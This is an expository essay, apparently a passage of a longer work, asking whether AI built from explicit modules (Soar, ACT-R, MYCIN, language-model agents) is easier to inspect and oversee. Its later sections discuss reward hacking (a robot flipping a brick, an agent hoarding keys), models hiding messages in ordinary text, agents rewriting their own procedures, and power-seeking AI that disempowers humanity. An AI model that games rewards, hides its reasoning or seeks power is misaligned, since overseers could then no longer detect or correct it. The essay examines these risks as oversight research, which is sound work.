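# Does building AI from explicit cognitive modules make it easier to inspect and oversee?

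## What a cognitive module is and what an overseer needs from it

Some AI systems consist of named parts, such as a memory, a planner and an evaluator, that pass results to one another in a form people can usually read. Others are single neural networks trained end to end on the final task. Researchers have built modular systems for more than half a century, at first to model human problem solving, and the approach has returned in agents built on large language models. Its supporters expect modular systems to be easier to inspect and correct because a person can look at one part at a time.

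A module is a part of a system with a named job and defined inputs and outputs. An interface is the form in which one module passes results to another: symbols, scores for human-named concepts, ordinary text, or vectors, which are lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. This sense of "module" comes from software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram" and listed being able to study a system one module at a time among the expected benefits. He also wanted each interface to reveal as little as possible about how its module worked, so that a programmer could change one module without affecting the rest. This is awkward for anyone who wants modules to make a system easier to inspect, since Parnas designed his interfaces partly to hide things.

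Psychologists and philosophers use the word "module" in several other senses. In *Modularity*, Samuels (2026) distinguishes senses that include mental mechanisms that draw on little outside information, innate bodies of knowledge, and specialised products of evolution. An engineered planner doesn't have to fit any of these senses to count as a module.

An end-to-end network is a neural network that developers train as a whole on the final task, without assigning jobs to its parts in advance. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes the method as applying gradient-based learning to the whole system. Training repeatedly makes small changes to every adjustable number in the network to reduce the final error. A designer can also combine the two approaches by giving a network a vision part and a planning part and then training everything together, but the parts may not end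 up doing those jobs.

### Three families of modular system

Classical cognitive architectures are the oldest family. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent memories, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent. In designs such as Soar and ACT-R, a working memory holds the current situation and goals, a long-term memory holds facts and experiences, and another store holds if-then rules that act on the contents of working memory. Each cycle selects one internal action, which changes working memory and so triggers the next cycle. Learning can add facts and rules, but it cannot alter the modules or the connections between them.

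A neurosymbolic system joins neural networks to explicit rules or programs. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition, though most of its systems combine some kind of logic with degrees of belief. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types. The type that best fits the modular idea, described in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), uses a network to convert raw input such as pixels into symbols and a reasoner to work on the symbols. People can trace how the reasoner gets from symbols to an answer, but they can't trace how the network gets from pixels to symbols in the same way, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) states. Two close relatives are concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them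 to predict the answer, and neural module networks, which assemble small trained networks with jobs such as "find" or "count".

A modular language-model agent uses separate calls to a language model for separate roles. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general scheme for such agents that borrows heavily from the classical designs. A working memory persists between calls. The program builds each prompt from part of that memory, sends it to the model, and parses the reply back into named variables. A repeating cycle proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. Ordinary text replaces the formal symbols of the older systems, and the model does much of what hand-written rules used to do. The drawback, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, is that a language model's billions of parameters are not legible in the way those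 rules were.

### A travel-booking agent

A small invented agent of this last type makes the issues concrete. A user asks for a trip to Lisbon in June for at most 500 euros. The memory stores the budget. The planner searches for trips and lists them with prices and travel times. The chooser should take the fastest trip that the budget allows, and the checker should compare its price with the budget and block payment if the price is too high. After one request the log looks like this:

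| Module | What it passed on |
|---|---|
| Memory | Budget 500 |
| Planner | Trip A: 430 euros, 11 hours. Trip B: 480 euros, 6 hours. Trip C: 610 euros, 3 hours |
| Chooser | Trip B, fastest within budget |
| Checker | Within budget: approved |

A diagram of the agent's parts, a record of what passed between them, and knowledge of what caused the agent to book trip B are three different things. Someone who reads this log may confuse them and feel that they know the cause.

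The diagram of four boxes with arrows describes how the designers divided the work, but the running system need not contain matching divisions. Parnas illustrated this with two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules, noting that the two versions could conceivably be the same program after assembly. Samuels recounts a complaint from critics of early psychology that explaining perception by a "faculty of perception" only renames the thing to be explained. Labeling a box "planner" likewise explains nothing until somebody specifies what the box computes and how.

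The record is the log, which can reproduce the messages exactly without showing how each module arrived at its message. A language model produced the words "fastest within budget." The model may have compared the three travel times, or it may have chosen trip B for some other reason and then generated the kind of sentence that usually follows a choice.

Learning what causes what takes an experiment, or something close to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of theories that treat causes as means of manipulating effects, and engineers take a similar approach. An intervention means changing an intermediate value on purpose to see whether the result changes as the design predicts. Here an engineer might overwrite "budget 500" with "budget 450" and run the agent again, expecting trip A. Ablation means disabling part of a system to measure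 what depended on it. Brain injuries have given neuropsychologists a natural version of this, as when patients lose the ability to recognise faces but keep their other abilities. Ablation results can be ambiguous. If an engineer removes the checker and a hundred bookings come out the same, the checker may be useless, or the chooser may have proposed nothing over budget that month.

Both techniques also work on networks that were not designed with modules. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) look for clusters that form during training. They then alter the network's weights before a run to learn what each cluster does.

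A displayed step or explanation is "faithful" when it matches what the system actually used to reach its result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also warn that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Verification is indirect, because nobody can look at a model's decision process and compare it with the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one workable criterion, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, a reader who trusts the explanation "fastest within budget" should predict that the model will choose trip C if the budget rises to 700. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful,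 and ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks and inputs.

### Four tests

Four questions decide whether a modular design gives an overseer something to work with:

1. Does each module do its named job?
2. Does everything relevant pass through the interface?
3. Does changing an intermediate value change the result as the design predicts?
4. Do overseers who have the display find more faults than overseers who do not?

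The travel agent could fail any of these while its log looks normal.

The checker's named job is to compare a price with the budget. If its developers trained it on past bookings in which most of the affordable trips left midweek, it may have learned to approve midweek departures instead. Trip B leaves on a Wednesday and costs 480, so "within budget" is true, and the fault stays hidden until the chooser wrongly forwards a Wednesday trip that costs 900. Glasmachers warns that when developers train modules together, nothing in the training forces a module to learn its role and only that role. A module can therefore also take over another module's job. A planner that always lists one sensible trip beside two hopeless ones has in effect made the chooser's decision, but the log will still show a list followed by a choice. To run this test, engineers compare each module's output with the right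 answer, preferably on cases where the likely shortcut would give a different one.

The interface between planner and chooser carries three trips with their prices and times. Suppose the developers, for convenience, also send the user's whole conversation with every model call, and the user once mentioned a loyalty card with a particular airline. The chooser takes trip B because that airline flies it. Every line of the log is still true, since trip B is the fastest within budget, but the log doesn't mention the loyalty card, which decided the choice. An overseer can test for this by holding the planner's list fixed, deleting the remark about the card, and checking over many requests whether the choices change. In Fodor's account of the mind, a mechanism is "informationally encapsulated" if it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's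 *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes this property as more or less essential to a module in Fodor's sense. Engineers have to build it in, and they sometimes leave exceptions on purpose. In the architectures that Laird describes, modules share data only through working memory, apart from one direct link between perception and motor control. An overseer who monitored only working memory would miss any data sent over that link.

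To test intermediate values, an engineer raises the stored budget from 500 to 700 and reruns the request. If the chooser follows the design, it should now pick trip C, which takes three hours and has become affordable. Instead it picks trip B again, because it always picks the middle-priced trip. At a budget of 500, this habit and the intended rule pick the same trip, so an engineer reading an ordinary log could not tell which one the chooser was using. This chooser also fails to do its named job, so the two tests overlap, but only the test of the job requires known right answers. An engineer can find out whether the budget matters by editing it and rerunning the system, without knowing which trip is best for the user.

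The remaining test is whether human reviewers notice the mistakes a log records. Suppose that every module is sound and the log is faithful, but one day the planner searches July instead of June. The log shows the July dates in the middle of a long entry that ends with the word "approved", and a reviewer with sixty bookings to check reads only the last line. A reviewer who had only the ticket might have looked at the date.

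A display that helps people make better decisions is not necessarily faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Because a display can have either usefulness or faithfulness without the other, researchers have to measure them separately.

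### Inspecting and overseeing

Inspecting a system means finding out what it did. Overseeing it means being able to stop it or correct it. Somebody who reads the travel agent's log on Monday and has no authority over the agent inspects without overseeing. A user who gives the agent a payment card with a limit of 500 euros has some real control and needs no log at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, put both sides into their definition of human oversight: people monitor the system and step in when action is required, which takes the understanding to recognise that moment and the control to do something about it. (They call stepping in "intervening", a broader use of the word than the experimental one above.)

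How much control a person has depends on when they can act in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "gate", whose contribution the system needs to produce a decision, from a human "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The user is a gate if the travel agent cannot pay until they click "confirm", and a switch if it pays after ten minutes unless they cancel. A manager who reviews last week's bookings is also a switch by Baum and Laux's definition, but can only change how the agent handles the next trip, not a ticket it has already bought. The card limit belongs to another type, which they call anticipatory, where the person sets the bounds in advance and may revise them later.

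Modules matter to both inspection and oversight because a user can change what passes through an interface as well as read it. Marra and colleagues count this among the attractions of neurosymbolic systems, where a user who spots a wrong symbol can correct it and improve the prediction that follows. In the travel agent, a user who sees "budget 500" and remembers the cost of the hotel can change the line to 450 and let the other modules continue from there. The correction helps only to the extent that later modules use that line. The chooser that always takes the middle price would still pick trip B, at 480, even though the log showed the new budget, and only the checker could then catch the mistake.

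## The case for readable symbols and rules

In a program made of explicit if-then rules, an engineer can find the line that compares a price with a budget, which nobody can do in a language model. If a rule-based travel agent always chose the middle-priced trip, an engineer could search its rules and find either one that prefers middle prices or none that mentions the budget. Defenders of symbolic systems call them transparent by construction because the machine runs the same rules that an inspector reads.

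The idea of building AI from symbols predates concerns about overseeing it. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, proposed that a system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Newell later developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar's working hypothesis, according to Laird's (2022) *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, is that there is enough regularity above the level of neurons to capture what the mind does. Most of Soar's knowledge therefore consists of symbol structures, and Laird says one of their advantages is that they leave reasoning open to introspection.

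In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that readable models are better for overseeing high-stakes decisions than unreadable models explained by a second, simpler one. The simpler model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten misdescribes it the tenth time, and users can't tell which cases it gets wrong. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age, sex and number of earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool whose workings are secret. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts like these, rather than for data such as photographs, where individual pixels have no such meaning.

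Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, also argues that deep networks are harder to build up piece by piece and to debug than ordinary programs. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, say that brain-inspired designs in general are more explainable. How much an inspector can learn about a system depends on details that such a broad claim leaves out. Soar is documented thoroughly enough to check these details.

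### Soar on a jug puzzle

*Part V* of the Soar tutorial, which covers planning and learning, uses an old puzzle in which an agent has a five-gallon jug, a three-gallon jug and a supply of water, and must end with exactly one gallon in the small jug. Suppose the agent is one move from the end, with the small jug full and three gallons in the large jug, which has room for two more. Working memory contains these facts as labelled entries (for the large jug, volume 5, contents 3, empty 2), and an inspector can print them at any time.

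Older rule-based programs put an action and its conditions into a single rule. Laird explains that Soar splits this knowledge into separate rules that propose, evaluate and apply an "operator", Soar's term for a possible action.

The cycle begins with rules that propose actions. One rule proposes filling any jug that has room, and others propose emptying or pouring. Here they produce four candidates: fill the large jug, empty the large jug, empty the small jug, or pour the small jug into the large one. Each candidate appears in working memory under its own name, so an inspector can see which options the agent had and notice if a sensible one is missing.

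Evaluation rules then record preferences among the candidates, such as "better than", "best" or "reject". When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure, the same in every Soar agent, uses these preferences to select one operator. Application rules carry out the operator by changing entries in working memory. An inspector who disagrees with a choice can look up the preferences that decided it and the rules that created them.

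Now suppose the programmer wrote no evaluation rules, so Soar has no basis for choosing among the four candidates. Many programs would choose at random, but Soar registers an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) emphasises that each impasse has a type. An agent may have no proposals, too many proposals and no way to choose, or a selected operator that it doesn't know how to apply. Here, working memory gains an entry that reads "tie" and lists the four candidates. An inspector can see from this entry exactly what knowledge was missing, which they couldn't see from the travel agent's log.

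The impasse opens a substate, a temporary workspace in which the agent runs the same cycle to decide which operator to choose. The tutorial's standard rules copy the jugs and try each operator on the copy. Pouring moves two gallons and leaves one in the small jug, which is the goal. The rules evaluate that trial as a "success", which becomes a "best" preference for pouring in the original state. This resolves the tie, and Soar deletes the substate.

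However, the agent tries the candidates in random order, and it may begin by emptying the large jug. It cannot judge the result immediately, so it keeps solving the puzzle inside the copy, where it meets another tie and opens another substate. An inspector can follow this stack of substates as it forms, but the stack can grow long, and the agent does not keep it. Soar has an episodic memory that records past situations, but according to Laird it stores snapshots of the top state only, not the substates. Someone who checked this memory afterwards would find the agent's choice but not the deliberation behind it. They could review the deliberation only if an engineer had switched on a separate trace.

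### Tracing a learned rule to its source

Soar can turn such an episode into a new rule through a process called chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces it back through the rules that created it and the entries those rules tested, until it reaches facts that existed before the impasse. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. For the jugs, the rule would be roughly "if the goal is one gallon in the small jug, both jugs hold three gallons, and pouring the small jug into the large one is proposed, prefer that pour." The next time the agent reaches this position, it chooses that pour without a tie.

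The documentation of Soar's *explain* command shows how an engineer can trace a learned rule back to its origin. In its example, an agent that moves blocks with a gripper has learned a rule with fourteen conditions and two actions. The command lists the five rule firings that the rule summarises, and gives the level of problem solving and the moment in the run at which the result appeared. The engineer can then step through the firings and see which earlier firing supplied the fact for each condition. No comparable list exists for a weight in a neural network, which is the sum of small adjustments from a vast number of examples.

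Soar's developers built this tool because, as they concede in their documentation, the complexity of the learning process makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". The tool records only on request, and it has to be recording while the rules are being formed.

The Soar tutorial has a good example of tracing an error to a readable rule. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank. When the boat, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the right bank, the agent can learn to reject any move that takes one missionary to the left. That is correct if the missionary travels alone, since the one left behind would face two cannibals. But if a cannibal travels too, the move leads to the solution, and the agent may stall after rejecting it. The error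 comes from the hand-written rule for moving people, which didn't test how many kinds of passenger were in the boat, so chunking had no such test to copy. Once the programmer adds that one condition, the agent learns to reject the move only when the missionary travels alone.

A reader can state the fault in a sentence, trace it to a particular rule, and predict what the repair will do. Few diagnoses of a neural network offer nearly as much. However, the puzzle is tiny and its right answer is well known, and even so the tutorial calls the problem "subtle".

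Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the manual chapter on chunking, lists several other ways in which sound reasoning can produce an unsound rule, and the developers have not yet written safeguards against all of them. The chapter also shows how much the readability of rules depends on the way an agent learns them. Under an older version of Soar, an agent that did subtraction learned 1,263 rules, each tied to particular digits, while under the current version it learns eight. Eight rules are much easier to review, although each takes longer to understand because it contains variables and inequalities instead of plain numbers.

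### ACT-R and the numbers behind the rules

John Anderson and his colleagues designed ACT-R to model human thought, including how long people take and what mistakes they make. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules for vision, hand movement, memory and goals, each with a buffer that can hold one item. A central system of rules can read the buffers but nothing else inside the modules. It fires one rule per cycle, and each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

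When an ACT-R model adds three and four, its goal buffer holds the problem. A rule matches that goal and requests a fact about three and four from memory, which places "3 + 4 = 7" in the retrieval buffer. Another rule copies the seven into the answer. An inspector always knows which rule fired and has less to read at each step than in Soar because the buffers are small. Learning is visible as well. ACT-R can merge two rules that fired in succession into one that goes directly from the problem to the answer. Laird notes that the new rule starts with a low rating, so the model usually has to learn it several times before it replaces the original two.

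The difficulty comes when memory also contains a wrong fact, "3 + 4 = 8", which a child might have picked up from a miscount. Both facts fit the request, and ACT-R retrieves the one with the higher activation. It calculates the activation A of a fact i like this:

A(i) = B(i) + Σ W(j) · S(j,i) + noise

B(i) = ln( Σ t(k)^−d )

B is the base level, which reflects past use. Each t(k) is the time since one earlier use of the fact, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5, so recent and frequent use raises B. The sum in the upper line adds the effect of the current context. W(j) is the attention on item j in the buffers, and S(j,i) is the strength of its association with the fact. Random noise represents the variability of human memory.

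Suppose the model used the right fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. Its base level is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51. Suppose the model also used the wrong fact three times, all about 25 seconds ago. That fact's base level is ln(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2), which is also about −0.51. If the context favours neither fact, noise determines whether the model answers seven or eight. An inspector can print both activations but can't tell from them why the wrong fact competes equally with the right one. The explanation is in the history of when each fact was used, which the base level reduces to a single number.

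Rules have a number too. When several rules match, ACT-R prefers the one with the highest utility U, again with some noise. In recent versions it learns utility from reward R by a simple update:

U(new) = U(old) + α · (R − U(old))

With a learning rate α of 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 5 to 6. The update applies to every rule that has fired since the last reward, but rules that fired earlier receive less credit. A rule that did nothing useful therefore also gains utility if it fired shortly before a success. A high utility shows that good results have tended to follow the rule, but not whether the rule contributed to them.

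Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, saw this tuning to the statistics of the environment as a source of the theory's power, and a fixed list of rules would probably need something like it. But it limits the claim of transparency by construction, because when more than one rule applies, learned numbers determine which one the system uses. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular utility matters has to change it and run the model again, as with any other learned quantity. The agent can't tell the engineer, because its own rules cannot read these numbers, which both ACT-R and Soar keep behind what Laird calls a "wall".

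### What a rule leaves out

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. A doctor who typed "why" in reply to one of its questions would see the rule that had prompted it. The best-known objection to readable rules came from William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. Clancey (1983) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules were not enough for teaching.

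One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The program could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and discolours developing teeth. Without that reason, a student can't judge when to break the rule, as a doctor might if a child's life depended on the drug. Another rule applied to alcoholic patients over seventeen. Its author had put the age condition first so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. MYCIN couldn't explain this reasoning because it was recorded only in the order of the two conditions.

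These rules were faithful in the sense that MYCIN really did use them. They showed what the program did, but not why it was right to do it. Clancey responded by putting more into symbols. He and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, which keeps its medical facts separate from its diagnostic strategy and states the strategy explicitly, for instance as a rule to consider a general class of disease before its members. The program could then explain why it asked a question at that stage of the consultation. But the strategy doesn't include the chemistry behind the tetracycline rule. Somebody would have to write that down too, and a reader could still ask for the reason behind each reason given.

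In Soar, a programmer may leave part of what makes an answer correct to the evaluation rules, which steer the agent toward good candidates. The Soar manual warns that chunking will then produce a rule that omits the evaluation rules' tests, much as MYCIN's rules omitted their authors' assumptions. A setting that includes these tests is off by default.

### What happens at six thousand rules

XCON had a different weakness. It still performed well as it grew, but its engineers found it harder and harder to modify. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. It began with fewer than a thousand rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had reached 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year as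 the company's products changed.

Each of XCON's rules was still legible, but nobody could easily tell what changing one would do, because any rule may respond to whatever another rule leaves in working memory. In a passage that Anderson and colleagues quote, Newell wrote that any bit of behaviour has "causal tendrils that extend back through large parts of the total cognitive system". He was arguing for studying whole minds, but the description fits XCON equally well.

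Digital responded with a new language called RIME, and its engineers began rewriting the system in it. RIME divides the work into separate problem areas and gives each rule a declared role, such as proposing an operator, pruning the candidates or applying the chosen one. This makes explicit the order of events, which the old rules had left to side effects. Clancey's repair was similar, and Soar has a similar split built in between proposing, evaluating and applying operators. The largest system that Laird lists, a set of simulated military pilots called TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules, so symbolic programs can function at that size.

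These histories support a narrower case for symbolic systems. Anyone can read a rule and check whether it mentions the budget, but understanding thousands of rules together takes good organisation, which people have to design and maintain. It is also unclear whether hand-built systems can do as much as learned ones. Laird, after forty years with Soar, writes that "essential elements" still seem to be missing.

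### Letting a symbolic part check a learned one

Most people who hold this view today would still use learning. Marcus argues for hybrids, and in one popular arrangement a trained network generates candidate answers and a symbolic part chooses among them or checks them. Soar contains a small example. It can learn numerical preferences from reward, but Laird points out that it uses them only when its other preferences don't settle a choice. A robot can have a hand-written rule against collisions from the first day and use learned numbers to choose among the remaining movements. Its safety then doesn't depend on what it has learned, as long as it recognises obstacles.

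Mathematics offers the best example. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing out their proofs in full detail, and a small core program checks every inference. It applies the same check whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, so a reader can accept a network's proof even if nobody understands how the network found it. Readers do have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement also passes.

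This works so well because mathematics has an exact standard for a finished proof. A symbolic checker in the travel agent could apply an equally exact rule about price, and would have stopped the 900-euro Wednesday trip that the trained checker approved. It could not apply such a rule to whether a trip is good, because nobody has written one that a program can test.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) tries to extend the arrangement to moral limits. GRACE gives an agent a separate moral module that uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to determine which broad types of action are permissible in the current situation. A decision-making module, which may contain a learned system, then chooses specific actions within those constraints to reach the goal. In a travel-booking agent, the moral module might allow "book" and "ask the user", forbid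 "use another customer's details", and leave the choice of flight to the language model.

The moral module derives its verdicts from a stored set of reasons, so it can give a justification as well as a rule. Clancey found that MYCIN lacked such justifications. An outside "moral advisor", who may be a human overseer or a committee, can object to a particular action and say why, and the module revises its reasons accordingly. People can read the correction afterwards. The list of permitted action types shows only what the agent was allowed to do, so an overseer must still compare it with the action the agent took to know whether the agent complied.

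In other hybrids, the learned part writes the rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into Soar rules, which an engineer can read before loading them. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, when Soar reaches an impasse, the program sends a description of it to a language model, and chunking converts the model's advice into a permanent rule. An inspector can read that rule and trace it to the impasse that produced it, but can't trace how the model arrived at its advice. The Soar tutorial cautions that "chunking is only as good as the problem solving" behind it. A rough numerical guide to progress helped the tutorial's puzzle-solving agent find solutions faster, until chunking was switched on and preserved the guide's mistakes as rules.

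GRACE also depends on a learned or fallible step, because its moral module has to interpret what the agent observes before reasoning about it. If the module mistakes another customer's card for the user's own, it will reason correctly from that mistake and conclude that payment is permissible. Training can also produce reasoning shortcuts, in which symbols have the wrong meanings even though every rule holds and the answers are right. Checking the rules alone will not reveal this fault.

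## The case for language-model agents built from roles

Engineers had to write and revise XCON's thousands of rules by hand. A language model can suggest a flight or a pair of boots without such rules because it learned general knowledge from a vast amount of text. People who defend agents built from roles accept that nobody can read this knowledge inside the model, but they want everything around the model to be readable.

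The best argument for these agents is that they could not pursue a harmful plan over many calls without leaving the plan in writing. A language model by itself keeps no memory between calls. Suppose an agent makes fifty calls to the model to plan and book a trip. Anything in the twelfth call that affects the fortieth has to pass through text that the program has stored, and a person can read, change or delete that text.

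### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Much of this thinking goes back to work on "factored cognition" at Ought, a nonprofit research lab. Factored cognition breaks a hard question into pieces so small that someone who sees only one piece can answer it, and someone else can check the answer. To judge whether a medical trial supports a new drug, one worker might find out how the researchers assigned patients to groups, another count the patients who dropped out, and a third combine the answers. The workers can be people or calls to a language model.

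Process supervision applies a similar idea to training by having a grader score each step of a model's work. Developers often reward a model only for its final result. If a travel-planning model is rewarded whenever customers rate their trips highly at the time of booking, it may learn to leave long layovers out of its descriptions. Under process supervision, the grader lowers the score for the step that omits the layover, even if the customer was pleased.

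Neither idea gives designers a way to divide a particular problem, and some problems may not divide into pieces that make sense on their own. Many early agents also implemented only half of factored cognition, since they split tasks into subtasks but nobody checked the answer to each one.

### One cycle of a shop assistant

Sumers and colleagues proposed a scheme, CoALA, that describes the common design of these agents. One of their examples is an assistant that helps customers find products in a shop. Its semantic memory holds facts, in this case the catalogue. Its episodic memory holds past events, such as each customer's purchases and conversations. Its procedural memory holds know-how, some in the agent's program code and some in the language model's weights. Its working memory holds the current conversation.

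CoALA divides an agent's actions into external actions, which affect the outside world, for instance by showing a product or sending a message, and internal actions, which affect only the agent's memories. The internal actions are retrieval, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the language model to update working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

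Suppose a customer types that she needs boots for a wet walk in October. One cycle might run as follows:

| Stage | What happens | What the program can log |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Her message enters working memory | The message |
| Retrieval | The code finds a pair she returned as "too narrow", and twelve boots in the catalogue | The search and the records it found |
| Reasoning | The model produces "needs waterproof, wide fit" | The full prompt and reply |
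| Proposal | The model suggests showing boot A, showing boot B or asking about price | All three suggestions |
| Evaluation | Another call scores the suggestions 6, 8 and 5 | The prompt, the scores and any stated reasons |
| Selection | The code takes the highest score | The rule and the choice |
| Execution | The agent shows her boot B | The action and her response |

When the conversation ends, a learning action writes a summary of it into episodic memory.

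Like the travel agent's log, this one doesn't show why the model gave boot B an 8. The code is more dependable, because the rule "take the highest score" and the permissions are ordinary code that runs exactly as written. Sumers and colleagues would let the assistant read and write episodic memory but only read the catalogue and its own code, and the program can enforce this limit whatever text the model produces. They consider it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its own procedures, since it could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

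Real agents often have fewer stages and so leave less to inspect. ReAct, an influential early agent, produces one piece of reasoning and then acts without evaluating alternatives, so its log contains no rejected options. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, scores each of 551 fixed skills. An overseer could see the whole ranking but no written reasoning behind it.

CoALA also gives an overseer no special role. Its designers wanted modular agents mainly so that researchers could compare their work and companies could reuse parts, and they treat conversation with people as one more external environment. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes it as a flexible blueprint for a single agent. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says CoALA has become the standard reference for agent memory, but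 finds that it doesn't specify different rules for how facts and experiences should age. In the shop, "she takes a wide fit" should stand until better information replaces it, while "she was annoyed on Tuesday" should probably fade. Someone who corrects an entry in the agent's memory needs to know whether the corrected entry will stand or fade.

### Goals and thoughts in plain language

Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for about twenty years, argued in 2023 that language-model agents built from roles have a safety advantage. One of his examples was AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to split a user's goal into subgoals, act on them and judge whether each is complete. The user states the goal in ordinary words and can add others, such as avoiding harm. The subgoals are also in English, so a person can spot a bad one and change it before the agent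 acts. The program can put the original goals back into the prompt as often as necessary. It can also pause for human inspection when a plan might violate those goals, though Herd would not leave that judgement to the agent alone.

Herd thought the program could also control how long an agent deliberates. In one sketch, the model estimates an option's reward and risk. The program subtracts the risk from the reward, adds a number for time pressure, and prompts the model for another prediction of the outcome if the total is below 5. Herd admits that the rule looks arbitrary. An overseer who wants a more cautious agent can still find that line of code and change it, though the estimates come from the model.

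Herd's case is largely about incentives. Most other safety proposals require developers to train their systems differently, and it is unclear who would pay for that. He expected companies to build language-model agents anyway, because they are useful and cheap to experiment with, so any safety that came with the design would add very little cost.

Herd was right that such agents would spread, but developers now train models to produce long written reasoning before they answer, so a single call can do much of the planning that he expected a program to organise across many. He also warned that transcripts would soon grow too long for people to read without help from other tools, and that training might push models to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. His approach also left open how an agent's interpretation of its goals would stay the same as it learned.

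### Beliefs, desires and a calculation of risk

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the bolder claim in 2023 that language agents greatly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. They emphasise that the program gives each stored text a role, such as desire, belief or plan, and feeds the texts to the model so that plans follow from beliefs and desires. People already use beliefs and desires to predict one another. The pair's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. One of them, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. Anyone who read his stored goal and his plan for the day could predict this.

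They argue that written goals also avoid two common failures of training. Researchers once wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. Researchers could instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on top, and the model's common sense would rule out flipping. In another experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when it already had plenty, because it had come to treat them as a goal in themselves. An agent whose written goal is "open the chests" should infer that spare keys are useless.

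To turn this into numbers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from four probabilities by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. Each assumes that people build artificial general intelligence and that the statements above it in the table are true. The pair then tried a large and a modest reduction:

| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
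| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reductions are judgements, and the pair offer them as illustrations. The third row's reduction depends most directly on readable text, because it assumes that people can detect an agent's plan to seek power and shut the agent down. If the stored plans didn't help people detect this, that row would return to 0.4, and the lowest estimate would rise tenfold to about 0.5%. That is still far below 10%, so much of the pair's optimism comes from how easy it is to state goals in words.

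They also considered whether a powerful model might develop its own goals and insert them into the agent's plans. They replied that the model receives no information that its outputs drive an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could find it. The argument about memory doesn't depend on what the model knows. But the claim that the model lacks information about its role is outdated, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents and describe the available tools in the prompt. Sumers and colleagues had already expected agent work to reshape training.

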